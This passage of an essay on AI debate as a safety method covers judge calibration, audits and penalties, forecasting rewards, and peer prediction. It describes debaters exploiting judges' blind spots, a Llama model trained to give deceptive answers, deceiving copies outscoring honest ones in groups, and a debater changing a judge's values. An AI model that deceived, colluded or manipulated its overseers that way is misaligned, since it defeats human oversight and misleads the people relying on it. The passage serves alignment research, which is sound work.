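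The choice of questions also matters because trained debaters may lead the judge to very unusual ones. Irving notes that researchers can at least find these questions by running the debaters. They could therefore calibrate the judge on questions from real debates instead of everyday ones, and repeat this as the debaters change, but they would still need reliable answers to those questions.

### Asking a better judge

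One substitute for a score is the verdict of a slower, better-informed judge. Suppose a quick judge rules on 10,000 debates, and researchers give a random 200 of them to a panel of specialists who have a week for each. If the panel reverses 10 verdicts, the quick judge disagrees with the specialists on about 5% of all the debates, give or take 3 percentage points.

Random audits measure how often the judge goes wrong but miss most individual mistakes. Appeals could find more of them, because the losing debater often knows where the judge went wrong. Failed appeals would need to carry a penalty, though, because otherwise a debater would appeal every loss.

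Audits could also discourage debaters from exploiting the judge. Suppose a debater gains 1 point from a wrong verdict in its favour, and the panel reviews 2% of verdicts. The penalty for a reversed verdict would have to exceed 49 points for cheating to lose points on average, since 0.98 × 1 equals 0.02 × 49. If the panel recognises only half of the wrong verdicts it reviews, the penalty would have to exceed 99 points. If the panel never recognises a certain kind of mistake, no penalty will discourage it, and training will push debaters towards causing it.

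*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes an AI judge that searches the web for evidence when it is too uncertain about an answer. If it is still too uncertain after searching, it gives no verdict and refers the case to a person. The researchers can set the uncertainty threshold so that, with high confidence, the error rate on the cases the judge decides stays below a chosen limit. This guarantee covers cases drawn from the same source as those used to set the threshold. The researchers didn't carry out the human review, so they haven't shown whether a person would judge the referred cases correctly. And if a debater completely fools the judge, the judge's uncertainty may be too low for it to refer the case.

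Kenton and colleagues expect AI to do most of the judging in future, while people design the rules of debate and audit the results. Other AI models could help with the audits, but *Automated alignment is harder than you think* warns that models with the same training data and parameters are likely to make the same mistakes.

More time and expertise don't always help either. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether. A panel of the best of them would probably have upheld a verdict in its favour, however long they had to think. Physicists gave up the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of special relativity in 1905.

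### Waiting for events

Debaters could make forecasts and receive a reward that depends on what happens. Suppose a debater says that an event has probability r. Let Y be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score, which Afrin and Shihab also used to grade their judges, gives the debater a penalty of (r − Y)². If the debater really believes that the probability is b, it expects a penalty of

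$$b(1-r)^2 + (1-b)r^2 = (r-b)^2 + b(1-b)$$

The debater controls only the first term on the right, which is smallest when r equals b, so the debater does best by saying what it believes.

Suppose Alice gives a new bridge a 70% chance of opening by June, and Bob gives it 40%. Whoever has the larger penalty pays the other the difference:

| | Alice's penalty | Bob's penalty | Alice's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
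| The bridge opens by June | 0.09 | 0.36 | +0.27 |
| It doesn't | 0.49 | 0.16 | −0.33 |

If the true chance is 70%, Alice gains 0.7 × 0.27 − 0.3 × 0.33 = 0.09 on average, although she loses three times in ten.

The size of the reward matters, because giving a fixed prize to the better forecaster, as in a normal debate with a winner and a loser, would encourage exaggeration. Suppose both debaters believe the bridge has a 70% chance of opening on time, and Bob says so. Alice can say 71%, which will be closer if the bridge opens on time, so she expects to win the prize 70% of the time.

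Comparing forecasters also takes many questions, for the same reason that it takes many games to tell which of two masters is stronger. If Alice says 70% and Bob says 40%, about 40 independent forecasts like this one would usually show that she is better. If Bob said 65% instead, it would take about 1,300.

The payments don't depend on anyone's opinion of the arguments, but people still have to write the questions and decide what happened. "Will the bridge open by June?" is fairly easy to settle, though the debaters might disagree about whether opening it only to cyclists counts. "Will the bridge be good for the city?" would need another judge. If the city has to choose between a bridge and a tunnel, nobody will find out how the rejected one would have turned out.

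Waiting is also slow. Training on ten-year forecasts would take at least ten years unless the researchers used past events that the debaters didn't know about, such as the finished research projects mentioned earlier. It can also be dangerous. If the question is whether a powerful AI system is safe to release, researchers may find out that the debater was wrong only through a catastrophe.

### Scoring reports against each other

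Peer prediction scores a person's report by how much it helps predict another person's report, so it needs no answer key or later event to check against. If two people have looked at the same thing, an honest account from one should make it easier to guess what the other will say.

Suppose two engineers, Carol and Dan, inspect different parts of a bridge and each report that it is sound or unsound. A third person, the predictor, knows from experience that half of all reports say "sound" and that two engineers agree 80% of the time. Carol's score is

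$$\ln \Pr(\text{Dan's report} \mid \text{Carol's report}) - \ln \Pr(\text{Dan's report})$$

If Dan agrees with her, she scores ln 0.8 − ln 0.5, or about 0.47. If he disagrees, she scores ln 0.2 − ln 0.5, or about −0.92. Here are her average scores if the predictor always expects honest reports:

| Carol | Dan | Carol's average score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Honest | 0.19 |
| Always says "sound" | Honest | −0.22 |
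| Reports the opposite | Honest | −0.64 |
| Reports the opposite | Reports the opposite | 0.19 |
| Always says "sound" | Always says "sound" | 0.47 |

As long as Dan is honest, Carol does best by being honest too. But if they both reverse their reports, they lose nothing. If they agree to call every bridge sound without inspecting it, they score higher than honest engineers until the predictor adjusts. After that they score zero, because Carol's report no longer helps predict Dan's.

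Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) tried the method on language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. In their theory, if everyone starts with the same expectations and the predictor reports its probabilities honestly, then honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. They extend a weaker version of this result to large groups whose expectations differ. The theory doesn't cover groups of models that collude.

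They first trained Llama 3.1 8B to give deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. Then they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, and it recovered most of its accuracy. The predictor was about a sixtieth of Llama's size. Training on a language model's ratings of the answers worked less well, even when that model was nearly as big as Llama. Peer-prediction training made little difference to a Llama model that hadn't been trained to deceive, so the experiment shows that the method can repair a damaged model but not that it can make a normal one more truthful.

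Small predictors often did better than large ones at telling honest models from deceptive ones. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a strong predictor can work out much of the answer alone, while a weak one has to rely on what the other models say, so a misleading report harms the weak one's predictions more and gets a lower score.

Collusion was a problem in practice too. The researchers had four copies of Llama answer questions and told some of them to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter predictor, the deceivers scored worse than the honest copies when there was one of them, but better when there were two or three. A much smaller predictor still scored the honest copies higher with two deceivers, but gave mixed results with three. The deceivers weren't coordinating their lies, which copies of the same model could probably do quite well.

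The correlation between a model's peer-prediction scores and its accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.82 in biology, 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. So the scores tracked accuracy well in mathematics, where a program can often check the answers anyway, but hardly at all in the humanities.

Peer prediction rewards reports for being informative about each other, which isn't quite the same as being true. If Carol and Dan both learned from a textbook that wrongly calls a certain kind of crack harmless, they can report honestly, score well and miss the danger. Somebody has to decide whether their reports are independent enough to trust.

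### How the judge's honesty affects the debaters

A calibrated judge can still be useless for training. If half of the questions in a yes-or-no set have the answer yes, a judge who always says 50% is perfectly calibrated, but the debaters can't learn anything from the judge's verdicts.

abramdemski's objection to honest judging, which he illustrated with the debater who wouldn't explain why a list of numbers added up to 92, is also about what debaters learn. Early in training, debaters are unreliable, so a sensible judge doesn't put much weight on what either of them claims. If Bob catches Alice in a lie, that is little evidence that his own answer is right, so an honest judge may not reward him for it. Late in training, whoever answers first will usually have chosen the best answer. A judge who knows this may ignore the second debater's criticisms, and then the first no longer has to be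 careful.

abramdemski considered two stricter rules. If the judge treats every unrefuted statement as true, the debaters compete for the last word. If the first debater to say something false loses, it is safest to say as little as possible.

Under Christiano's rule, an unchallenged statement counts as one the debater could have defended, which gives debaters a reason to explain themselves. In the same discussion, he described a later version of OpenAI's rules, under which debaters returned to the main question after settling a smaller dispute, and an indefensible claim still counted against the debater who had made it. He also thought that the two ways of judging would eventually give the same verdict, because if debate works, the better answer wins, and a judge who knows this will honestly believe the winner. He didn't offer this as a reason to think that debate works. In his experience,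 the judge's instructions hadn't been a major obstacle.

Other replies dealt with debaters who give the same answer or benefit from going first. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, suggested discarding debates in which both debaters give the same answer, or giving debaters a bonus for disagreeing and phasing it out during training. abramdemski thought the judge might not need to know which debater had answered first, but worried that the debaters would find ways to reveal it. Kosoy proposed using four AI systems, two to choose the answers and two to argue for them. A coin toss would decide which answer was the main one and which the challenger, and neither the judge nor the two arguing systems would see the result.

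By the end, abramdemski thought that ideas like these could address his concerns about a modest form of debate, in which the judge can understand the whole argument. He was still sceptical about using debate for arguments too large for anyone to read, which were Christiano's main interest.

### When the verdict helps to decide the answer

So far, the judge has been trying to match a right answer that exists independently, but questions of value may only partly have such an answer. For example, the job that pays £8,000 more but adds an hour of travelling a day pays about £36 for each extra hour of travel, over 220 working days. Whether the person deciding should take it depends on whether an hour at home is worth more than that to him.

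One view is that the right answer is whatever the judge would conclude if he understood the facts and had heard the best arguments on both sides. His verdict after a good debate then partly determines the right answer, much as the rules of Go determine what counts as winning. Rewarding debaters for persuading him is less of a problem here, because there is no separate truth about the value of his time that his verdict could get wrong.

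His verdict can still be wrong. He may have misread the salary or not know how tiring the journey is. An audit would make sense here too, such as asking him again after he has tried the journey for a month. Lee and colleagues adopt a simpler version of this view for all kinds of answers. They count an answer as correct if people judge it correct, and assume that people either agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements.

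But a debater could win by changing what the judge cares about. Suppose he values an hour at home at £50 until Alice convinces him that successful people don't mind travelling. He then values it at £30, takes the job and sincerely thinks he was right. Her advice was good by his new values and bad by his old ones, but training would reward her either way. She might even find it easier to change his values than to find him a job that suits them.

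Researchers could hold debaters to the values the judge had before the debate. But people sometimes realise through argument that they have been caring about the wrong things, and this rule would treat that as manipulation. A better test might be whether the judge still holds his new opinion after a week's reflection, a good reply from Bob and an explanation of how Alice chose her arguments. This would probably catch crude manipulation, but somebody would have to decide which changes of mind to accept, which is also a question of value.

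The case for treating the judge's verdict as the right answer is therefore strongest for personal choices that people can reverse if they regret them. It is much weaker for issues like immigration policy, where the verdict affects millions of people who never heard the debate and might have judged it differently.
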